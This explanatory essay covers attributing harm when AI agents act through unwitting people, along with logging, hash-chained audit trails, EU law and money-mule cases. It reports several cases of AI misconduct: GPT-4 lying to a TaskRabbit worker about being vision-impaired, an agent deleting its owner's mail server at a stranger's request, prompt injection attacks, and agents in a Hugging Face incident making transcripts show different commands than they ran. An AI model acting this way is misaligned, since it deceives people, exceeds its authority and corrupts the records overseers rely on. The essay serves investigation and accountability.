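# Attributing harm when AI agents act through unwitting people

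## Who can be behind a harm that an innocent person carried out

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who or what was behind an act. Police officers do it after a shooting, and security analysts do it after a computer break-in. An AI agent is a model joined to tools and a control loop, which let it take many steps towards a goal, such as reading email, filling in forms, spending money and writing to strangers. Agents complicate attribution because some of those strangers then run errands for them. If an errand turns out to be part of a theft, the person on the security camera may know less about the theft than anyone else involved.

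In an invented case, Ines, who manages the office of an accountancy firm, asks the firm's AI agent to get back the laptops that the firm sent out for repair. The agent posts a job on an online marketplace, offering £30 to collect three boxed laptops from a repair shop, using the collection codes it provides, and leave them in a parcel locker across town. Tom does the job. Two of the laptops belong to the firm, but the third belongs to a dental clinic, and a week later somebody is selling the clinic's patient records.

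Ines is the *user*, the person who gives the agent its task. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, in this case an IT contractor who connected it to a mailbox and a payment card. Often the user and the deployer are the same person. The *developer* trained the model, and the *provider* hosts it and keeps logs linked to customer accounts. Often one company does both. The marketplace carries the listing and the payment. Tom is the *intermediary*, a person whose action puts the agent's plan into effect. He is *unwitting* because he does not know the harmful purpose his action serves. The clinic and its patients are the victims. An *outside adversary*, someone who has no authority over the agent but redirects it, may also be involved, for instance by planting text in an email or stealing an account.

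These parties have no standard names in the literature. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the deployer the "operator" and the provider the "vendor". *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls the deployer the "owner" and anyone else who talks to the agent a "non-owner".

### Workers, gatekeepers and deployers

Tom is a hired worker who doesn't know the plan because the agent divided the job and showed him only one harmless task. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent preparing a terrorist attack by paying separate people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage and buy tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and none of them reveals the plan. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney, gives an example in which a stalker uses an agent to learn someone's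 routine. One worker confirms when a person leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address, and a third notes which car is parked outside at night. Only the agent and whoever instructed it have access to the whole plan.

A gatekeeper is someone whose approval the plan needs, such as a bank clerk, a system administrator or the volunteer who decides which code enters a software project. The repair shop assistant who checked a code and handed over a box is a minor example. Gatekeepers see more than hired workers do because their job is to judge the request, but the agent may have falsified what they see or pressured them. Krook reports a real case in which an agent published an article attacking a coder who had rejected its contribution. The coder took the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If the code had been harmful and the pressure had worked, the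 coder would have become the intermediary.

The deployer can also be an unwitting intermediary, when someone else redirects the deployer's agent. The deployer then contributes access rather than labour. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual machines. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at a non-owner's request, without the owner's knowledge or agreement. The owner was the victim here, but if the agent had deleted someone else's server, the owner would have looked like the culprit, because the account and the permissions were the owner's. Tom can use the listing and the payment to show that he was working for someone, whereas a deployer in this position has only a log of their own agent doing the damage.

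### Four explanations for the same errand

Four explanations fit everything Tom could tell an investigator.

The user may have wanted the harm. In that case, Ines, or someone at her keyboard, wanted the clinic's records and slipped an extra code into the list. Chocron and colleagues call this intentional harm, meaning that the agent's purpose was to cause the harm. Krook points out that such a user may first have to jailbreak the model, that is, bypass its developer's safeguards.

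The deployer may also have set the agent up carelessly. For example, the contractor may have given it a shared mailbox full of other people's collection codes and let it spend money without anyone's approval. Chocron and colleagues' examples of such failures include agents that retry a failed step forever, instructions as broad as "resolve all complaints", and a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service.

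The model may have gone beyond its instructions. In that case, nobody asked for the clinic's laptop, but the model treated every code it found as part of the job. Krook gives the example of a user who types "make me lots of money" and later discovers that the agent has founded a pyramid scheme, with hired people running its meetings. In a milder case from Chocron and colleagues, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages work, and the agent escalates to harassing customers.

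Finally, an outside adversary may have redirected the agent. Someone sent the shared mailbox an email containing hidden text that added the clinic's code and the locker's address. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect it.

Krook distinguishes only three sources of an agent's crime: the user's intent, misalignment (the model departing from what the user wanted) and interference by a third party. The list has no separate category for a careless deployer, and Krook elsewhere counts poor instructions and third-party attacks among the causes of misalignment. These categories may be enough for a lawyer asking whether the user intended a crime, but they are too coarse for an investigator who needs to know whether to look next at the contractor, the model or a stranger's email.

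Chocron and colleagues distinguish these cases, but the line between agent failure and deployer failure is unclear. They class the harassing agent as a failure of the agent and "resolve all complaints" as a failure of the deployer, yet the harassing agent's instruction, "reduce cancellations", is hardly narrower. Whether the harassment counts as the model's overreach or the deployer's bad drafting depends on how much a deployer may reasonably leave unsaid. Investigators cannot determine that from logs alone, so they need a standard to judge it by.

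### When more than one explanation is true

More than one of the four explanations can apply to the same harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from the study of aviation and industrial accidents, where investigators look for a chain of causes. The chain includes system factors, such as training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the web pages the agent reads; and cognitive errors, meaning failures in how the agent understands its situation, decides or acts. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from the other factors. In the paper's example, an agent sends a user's private data to a third party after a prompt injection. A malicious web page and weak filtering of what the agent reads both contributed, and if either had been absent, the agent might well not have sent the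 data.

Several parties could easily be behind the laptop case too. If an adversary's email sent the box to the locker, it worked only because the contractor let the agent act on anything in the mailbox and the model followed a stranger's instruction, so three explanations would be true together. For the deleted mail server, Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault, without choosing among them: the non-owner who asked, the agent that complied, the owner who set no access controls, the programmers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted control of the machine, and the provider whose training produced a model open to that kind of pressure. In such a case, an investigation can often establish what each party did and how much the outcome depended on it.

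Those contributions need not add up to a fixed total, and people do not judge them as if they did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave online participants in Britain and the United States short stories about a bank hack and asked them to score each party as a cause from 0 to 100. When a user asked an AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, the AI scored about 80 and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI still scored 62. Adding a developer who had skipped security testing lowered the user's scores but barely changed the AI's.

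Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it. The human then scored 83 as a cause, against the AI's 57, and also drew much more of the blame. That ought to worry anyone in Tom's position, but the result does not transfer directly, because the human in the story knew he was robbing a bank and the experiments did not test how people judge an unwitting person. The experiments do suggest that people readily blame a human who physically carries out the act, so investigators have reason to distrust their first impression of an intermediary.

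### Which machine, which human, which responsible party

"Who did this?" can mean several things. Herbert Lin's 2016 paper *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions about a computer break-in: which machine it came from, which person set it in motion, and which party is ultimately responsible. Lin illustrates them with an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has taken over her machine from a keyboard in Greece. The group's leader, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned that a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

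The machines are Karen's and the one in Greece, and the human is George. Lin thinks one could plausibly argue that the responsible party is Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. One cannot choose between them on technical evidence alone, because the choice depends on law, policy and politics.

None of these answers establishes the next. Tracing the attack to the computer in Greece does not show that George was using it, since someone may have stolen his login, and showing that he was using it does not reveal on whose behalf he acted. Lin grants that one answer often yields clues to another (a keyboard's language setting hints at who uses it), and he adds that which answer to seek depends on what the investigator wants to do. Identifying the machine may be enough to stop an attack in progress, but not to punish someone for it.

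When an AI agent runs on a provider's model, the question about the machine is largely a question about an account, because the provider logs each call to the model under an account. Chocron and colleagues, who aim to find that account, acknowledge that when planted text redirects an agent, the deployer's account remains responsible for the session but the attacker is the proximate cause. In the laptop case, the provider's logs would identify the contractor's account. The logs alone would not show that Ines typed the request, and even proof that she did would not show that she wanted the clinic's laptop.

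Lin's question about the human is harder to apply to the laptop case. He means the person who presses the keys or otherwise sets the intrusion in motion, and George does both in Lin's story. In the laptop case, Tom carried the box, Ines started the agent, and if the model overreached, no human chose the theft. Lin's closest example to Tom's situation is Susan, an office worker whose computer deleted a colleague's file, according to network records. She may be lying or forgetful, someone may have tricked her into it, or an intruder may have posed as her. Lin says that if someone tricked her, she only appears responsible, and the real question is who set the deletion in motion.

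That question assumes that somebody is behind the harm. Lin mostly treats attribution as work that begins once foul play is established, though he notes that the two inquiries sometimes overlap. With an AI agent they nearly always must, since the agent can send the same worker to the same counter by accident or as part of a plot. Lin also observes that when a leader in a decentralised organisation states an aim and a subordinate goes further than the leader wanted, responsibility is spread among them in no clear way. He was writing about people, but this remark carries over better than the first and describes a user and an agent rather well.

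### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known story of a model using an unwitting person comes from a safety test of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and it shows how much a short account can leave out. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported that the model had deceived a real person to get a task done, but noted that some details were unclear. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies the episode as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones.

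ARC Evals, which ran the test, describes it in *The TaskRabbit example*. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They gave the model a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, a false name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands by hand and interpreted ambiguous ones generously. The model wrote the listing and offered $20, and a worker opened the account.

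The login page then showed another puzzle, and the model proposed handing it to a second copy of itself. A researcher deleted that line and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle, but the login page then showed a new one. When the model returned to the chat, before it had sent him the new puzzle, the worker asked half-jokingly whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him that it had a vision impairment, then sent him the puzzle. He replied with the answer, but the puzzle timed out before the model could use it, and the researcher ended the test.

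The testers set the task, supplied the false identity and the money, operated the browser, and gave the hint without which the worker might never have asked his question. The model worded the listing and told the lie. The database's category fits the lie better than the hiring, but the testers had already told the model to use a false name before it lied. Readers can separate these contributions to the 2023 test because ARC Evals kept the transcript and marked in different colours what the model wrote, what the researcher simulated and the one line of reasoning that the researcher replaced. Agents now hire people directly through marketplaces such as RentAHuman, with no researcher operating the browser.

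## Securing the records before they are lost

ARC Evals had the whole transcript of the TaskRabbit test, but no one has a complete record of the laptop case. Tom has his messages, the marketplace has the listing, the contractor has the agent's settings, the provider has the model's inputs and outputs, and the clinic knows which laptop is missing. A week passed before the patient records appeared for sale, and until then most of these parties had no reason to treat what they held as evidence.

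### Who holds which record

| Holder | Records | What they can show | How they may vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary (Tom) | Messages, receipts, photos, location history | The instructions he received and when he carried out each step | He clears a chat or replaces his phone |
| Marketplace | Task text, poster identifier, payment | The exact wording of the job, the account that posted it, the source of the money | The poster edits or removes the listing; the company deletes old data under its own policy |
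| Deployer (the contractor) | System prompt, tool permissions, memory files, action log | What the agent could do, its standing instructions, the steps it took | The session ends, the agent overwrites its memory, or someone "fixes" the settings after hearing of the theft |
| Provider | Model calls linked to a customer account | The text that the model received and produced, and whose account paid for it | Routine deletion, often within weeks; some customers have agreements that nothing is stored |
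| Victim (the clinic) | Network traffic, sign-in records, devices | What the thief reached, and when | Staff wipe and reuse devices; new log entries overwrite old ones |

Of these, the provider's deletion has the clearest timetable. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the companies stored nothing by default.

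Thirty days is a short time in which to trace an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the height of the attack at 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only a week later, on 20 July, even though it had trained and hosted the models and set up the agents. An investigator who starts from Tom must get the poster's details from the marketplace and then find the contractor before learning which provider to ask. The investigator can plant a canary, a distinctive signal for the agent to read, so that the provider can search for it later, but this is useless if the provider has kept no logs.

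The deployer's records can disappear sooner. Kainan and Hershman (2026) acknowledge in *Agentic process evidence* that the software running an agent already keeps transcripts, so they overstate the problem when they write that an agent's reasoning, decisions and tool calls vanish the moment its session ends. They work for the software company JFrog and are proposing their own log format. Their better point is that nothing links a transcript to its result. The contractor may have hundreds of transcripts, and unless one of them contains the listing number or the clinic's collection code, the investigator has to guess from the time of day which one is relevant.

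It is sensible to ask all five holders on the first day to suspend deletion, before anyone knows whose records matter. Whether they must comply depends on who asks and under what law.

### What the agent's records need to contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the information an investigation needs into three groups. Activity logs contain the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer or deployer gives the model), the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. System documentation covers how the developer trained and configured the system and what changed between versions. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, what it did with them, and their state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

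The paper lists which kinds of cause each item can help identify. The user's prompt and the outside material can help identify causes in the circumstances of the task. In the laptop case, they would show whether Ines or a stranger's email supplied the clinic's code. The model's reasoning and actions can help identify every kind of cause in the paper's scheme, although the written reasoning may not reflect everything that drove the action.

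One of their cases shows what is hard to establish without these records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories show that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. To settle that, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

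Reading the log may still leave open whether the model would have done the same thing without the email. Investigators can test that by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point, often with one thing changed. For that they have to freeze more than the conversation:

- The exact model version. The name a deployer requests can cover several versions, so Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. In their example, the second name carries a date that the first lacks.
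- The system prompt, along with the code that combines it with everything else the model reads.
- Tool outputs, meaning every email, web page and reply as the agent received it. The live mailbox is no substitute, because people will have deleted things since.
- Sampling settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word, and the random seed fixes how the chance falls out.
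- The agent's memory, as it stood before the errand. A copy made afterwards includes whatever the agent has written since.

The provider also has to keep the old model available to run. METR, an independent evaluator that studied the Hugging Face attack, wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even with this access, a re-run may not reproduce the original events, because the same request can take a different path each time, but the frozen records let investigators start many runs from the same point.

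### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A contractor who fears blame has a motive to edit the log before handing it over. Tamper-evident logging makes such an edit detectable. It relies on a hash, a short code that is computed from a piece of data and changes if the data does.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, links its log entries with hashes, which is the usual method. Each entry stores a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, which the system calculates from the first two and the entry's contents. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

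In a simplified example, we start with a fingerprint of 50. For each new entry, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read email 12 | 50 × 7 + 12 = 362 | 362 |
| 2. Sent 3 collection codes | 362 × 7 + 3 = 2,537 | 537 |
| 3. Paid £30 | 537 × 7 + 30 = 3,789 | 789 |

That evening the contractor's system sends the last fingerprint, 789, to an outside company. A week later the contractor changes "3 collection codes" to "2". Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 536, while the log has 537. The contractor can replace 537 with 536, but then the calculation for entry 3 gives 782 instead of 789. If the contractor changes that too, the log is consistent again, and the only trace of the edit is the 789 in the outside company's files.

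The toy rule is too weak for real use because the contractor could bring the last fingerprint back to 789 by also changing the payment to £37. Cryptographers designed SHA-256, the hash that *aiAuthZ* uses, to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, runs a related kind of log at internet scale. Deployers are more likely to skip the outsider than any other part of the technique. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's own domain may provide evidence of tampering, but its readers still have to trust the operator. The contractor can also freely rewrite anything added since the system last sent out a fingerprint,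 so it matters how often the system sends one.

### What an intact chain can miss

A chain protects only the events that were logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposed logging system, guarantees the integrity of recorded events but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event is recorded. If the contractor's software never logged the email with the hidden text, every fingerprint will match even though the email is missing from the record.

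A hash chain also cannot detect entries that were false from the start. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. They did this because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful substitutions, all small in scale.

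The remedy is a second record by a different writer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses the example of an invented firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records match on the recipient and the attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway recorded a delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no approval. That email therefore broke the policy, despite the confirmation in the agent's log. For a third email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration, and the paper's verdict is "undecidable". Under the paper's rule, the audit must then name the missing record rather than treat its absence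 as evidence of innocence or guilt.

An agent that works through people is easier to check in this respect than one that works alone, because it can't write the marketplace's listing history, the repair shop's collection book or the locker's opening times. If the shop handed over three boxes and the agent's log has two codes, something is missing from the log. But these outside records cover only the errand, not what the agent read beforehand. Investigators need that to tell whether the errand came from an adversary's email, Ines's own request or the model's overreach. The best independent record of what the agent read is the provider's copy of the text that reached the model, which may be gone in a month.

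### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to create and keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the requirement does not yet apply. Under Article 12 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*), these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This covers events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

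Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override both requirements. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The contractor who assembled Ines's agent might be the provider and the accountancy firm the deployer, while the company hosting the model might have neither role for this system.

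The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some systems in employment, education and essential services.
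- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

The rules don't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Most errand-running agents will probably stay outside these rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents, but the high-risk duties apply only to an agent that meets the high-risk test. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* contrasts an agent that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk, with one that summarises internal documents, which may have few duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the classification depends largely on the system's intended use. That test suits this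 kind of harm poorly, because Ines's agent was intended for nothing riskier than fetching laptops, and arranging a theft along the way doesn't change its intended use. Such an agent may still have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, because the Act's transparency duties apply outside the high-risk classes, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes. That disclosure might have made Tom more cautious, but it would not have preserved any logs.

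The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order a company to retain data needed to assess compliance with the Act. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a police force tracing a stolen laptop could not rely on that data.

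A duty to keep logs also doesn't ensure that anyone can find them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a given AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Draft standards for agent logs

Article 12 leaves the format open, and the standards that would specify it are unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. According to VDE, a German standards and engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers should monitor.

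Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, propose ways to keep logs specifically for agents, but they create no legal duty. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained log with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, its actions and their outcomes. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has a separate log operator sign the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a hash chain does, though a separate signer can still sign a false report.

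Zhao and colleagues found a more basic gap in AIMS, a draft on agent authorisation that an IETF working group has adopted. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Such a log could record that Ines's agent posted a job but omit the collection codes, the one detail the investigation depends on. OWASP, a software-security foundation, recommends recording those details in its guidance.

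### Privacy and cost

An agent's log also records everyone the agent dealt with. The contractor's copy of the shared mailbox contains emails from people who have never heard of the agent, and the task history contains Tom's movements. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy rules and storage costs lead companies to delete logs early, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting of incidents. They propose keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an investigation begins. Logs from agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions would be kept longer from the start. Published incident reports could use redacted logs.

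Encryption eases the conflict somewhat. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries and lets the holder disclose selected events. *aiAuthZ* can erase old contents permanently while the chain still verifies, because its hashes cover fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted text. Erasure protects the privacy of the people in the log, and the record still proves that the agent made a decision and how it turned out. But an investigator needs the email itself to check whether it contained hidden instructions. A lost email can't be recovered from its fingerprint, which can only confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine. Sharif's draft has the same problem because it protects privacy by hashing inputs and outputs.

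*Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a millisecond of added delay per event, which would address concerns about slowing the agent down but not about storage. Analyzing the logs can take far more resources than keeping them. For its investigation, METR sent two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for six days. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which they received free. Even so, their datasets lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and they had to reconstruct the message timestamps.

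## Finding out what the intermediary did and knew

An investigator will probably question Tom first, because the repair shop's camera and collection book point to him long before any log points to the contractor. His phone holds the agent's instructions as they reached him, which makes him a useful witness. He is also a suspect, and he would say he knew nothing whether or not he was guilty.

It makes sense, then, to start with questions whose answers other records can confirm: what the job was, who offered it, through which channel, for what pay and with what explanation. The investigator asks Tom what he noticed only after that, when there is a good deal to compare his answer with.

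The investigator needs the exact wording and time of each message about the job, because Tom's summary may leave out the detail that matters. If the listing contained the clinic's collection code from the start, whatever introduced it came before the agent posted the job. If the code first appeared in a later message, the investigator has a shorter period to search for the email or typed request that introduced it.

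### Who posted the job

Tom can give the name on the listing, but that may be of little use. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined what the records of one marketplace, RentAHuman, reveal about the people and programs that post on it. On 20 February 2026, in the site's first month, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible task listings. Each listing includes a poster identifier whose prefix depends on how the poster connected to the site.

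| Prefix | Channel | Listings | Who might be behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent_ | MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools | 47 | An AI agent working alone, or one with a person directing it |
| apikey_ | The site's interface for other programs | 52 | An agent, an ordinary script, or a person using a key by hand |
| user_ | The website, through a browser | 204 | A person, or software operating a browser |

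Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the site's server assigns the prefix and the poster cannot choose it, because each channel has its own login procedure. The prefix is therefore better evidence than a display name, but it identifies only the channel. The two programmatic channels account for 99 listings, which is a minimum for automated posting because software can also operate a browser. A person may have written any of those 99, so the count doesn't show how many listings came from AI agents, even as a minimum.

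The site also has a field for the type of poster, but it was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels, so checking it would not have helped a worker identify an agent. Display names were no more reliable. One MCP account posted 20 listings under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

That account typically left 28 seconds between listings, which is too fast for someone writing each one by hand. Other accounts reused nearly identical titles. One automated system's listings gave 127.0.0.1 as the address for returning results, which always refers to the computer using it. A worker who used it would have sent the answer to their own machine, so it seems unlikely that anyone checked the listings before they went out. These details are good evidence that software posted the listings. But a simple script could leave the same traces, and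 we can't tell from them who chose the task.

Mehta and Deshkumar report direct evidence of people using the site for abuse and suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their users had approved. They found no agents that outsiders had hijacked through prompt injection, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because a hijacked agent's listing would look like any other.

### What the pay and the explanation could have told him

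Tom's £30 would not have looked suspicious. The median offer on RentAHuman was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar's summary gives this as the median for abusive tasks, but it covers all listings except two joke offers of about a million dollars. Median pay for the different types of abusive task ranged from $1 for social-media manipulation to $60 an hour for impersonation.

Payment records can also miss people. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. An investigator who looks for intermediaries only among people who were paid could therefore overlook someone who did the task while applying for it.

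The study sorts abusive listings into six classes:

- reconnaissance and verification (12 listings)
- credential and account fraud (8)
- social-media manipulation (5)
- referral and promotion fraud (5)
- impersonation (4)
- help with one-time login codes (1)

These add up to 35, but the paper elsewhere counts 51 listings as abuse and does not explain the difference. The classes are therefore more useful for describing what people and programs asked for than for measuring how often they asked for it.

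The listings differ greatly in what a worker could have realised. One sought someone to represent a supplied professional profile in job interviews and daily work, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Anyone who took that job would know they were deceiving an employer. By contrast, seven listings asked people to phone a public library and report its opening hours. A caller would have no reason to suspect harm, and there may have been none. Mehta and Deshkumar count these listings as reconnaissance because the same arrangement could be used to check who is in a building, but they found no plot against the library.

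A strange request doesn't prove much on such a site either. JURIST lists jobs such as holding up a street sign for a photograph and finding a thirsty-looking tree to water. Moving laptops from a repair shop to a locker is unremarkable by comparison.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules for signs such as shared passwords, contact outside the platform, or many openings at low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had labelled as abuse. But they wrote the rules after labelling those listings, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch new ones. Tom's listing, with one worker, ordinary pay and harmless wording, would probably have passed all seven, which counts in his favour. If the poster had moved the conversation to a private messaging app and asked him to keep quiet, the investigator would have more reason to doubt him.

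### Ignorance and wilful blindness

American investigators already classify money mules, people who move money on someone else's behalf, by how much they know. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), divides them into three groups. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a larger scheme, and generally believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are "willfully blind" to what they are doing. Complicit mules know their role, and some recruit others.

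A wilfully blind person suspected something and avoided the question that might have confirmed it, so they may be as unable to describe the crime as someone who was ignorant. An ignorant person either saw nothing suspicious, or asked about what they saw and got a believable answer.

An investigator can't directly observe what the person knew, but can look at what warnings they received and what they did next. Suppose the third box had a label with the clinic's name on it. If Tom messaged the poster to ask why, and the agent replied that the two businesses shared a repair contract, the exchange supports his claim of ignorance. If he peeled off the label, it's hard to believe he suspected nothing.

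A person can move from one grade to another. According to IC3, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, so an investigator has to grade what someone knew at each step. Tom may have been ignorant when he accepted the job and wilfully blind by the time he reached the locker. Motive is less helpful. A U.S. Department of Justice booklet associates unwitting mules with trust in the job or the romance, and witting ones with financial gain or unwillingness to admit their role, but unwitting people who take paid errands also want the money.

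CBS News reports that a fraudster posing as an Army captain overseas recruited a man online. The man received $10,000, with instructions to withdraw it in small amounts and send it to a woman in Texas. An interviewer would want to know what he thought the small amounts were for. CBS News also reports that people the FBI considers unwitting get a stern warning and generally avoid prosecution, though even they can face penalties, according to a 2021 IC3 notice.

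Money mules are warned far more often than they are charged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* reports that agencies served about 2,970 warning letters in a single annual campaign and charged just over 20 people. The gap doesn't show how many mules were innocent, since a letter requires much less proof than a prosecution. Letters also make later cases easier to judge, because a mule who carries on after receiving one can no longer claim they weren't warned.

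### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

After a murder in Malaysia, investigators had far more evidence about what two intermediaries knew, but it still did not settle the question. On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur airport, attackers smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died within two hours. Police arrested Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both women said they had thought they were playing a prank for a television show.

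After her release, Siti Aisyah gave her account to the South China Morning Post. In January 2017, a taxi driver outside a Kuala Lumpur nightspot told her that a Japanese client was looking for someone to act in a reality show. The client, "James", paid her 400 ringgit (about $95) to smear baby lotion on three strangers in a shopping mall. She earned 20 ringgit per customer as a masseuse. James spoke neither English nor her language, so they talked through Google Translate. He later introduced her to "Chang", who took over. The newspaper identifies both men as North Korean agents.

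She had doubts, and said that when she raised them, James told her such shows were popular in Japan. On the day of the killing, Chang told her the target was an arrogant boss at his company who might get angry, so she should get away quickly. If her account is true, Chang had given her an innocent reason to hurry away, which would later look like a sign of guilt.

Other evidence supported parts of her story. The lead police investigator agreed in court that Chang had paid her for pranks on 3, 7 and 11 February, Malaysiakini reported. Her lawyer, Gooi Soon Seng, read out her Facebook post from 7 February, which mentioned her "last day shooting" and her hope that her contract would continue, according to Radio Free Asia's *Footage Does Not Show Indonesian Attacking Kim Jong Nam*. Gooi also said that Chang had given her money for a prank trip to Macau. The investigator couldn't confirm the payment,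 but her phone contained a message telling a friend about the trip, according to Gulf Times' *Murky details emerge in Kim Jong-nam's murder*. The post and the message are better evidence than anything she said after her arrest, because she wrote them before the killing.

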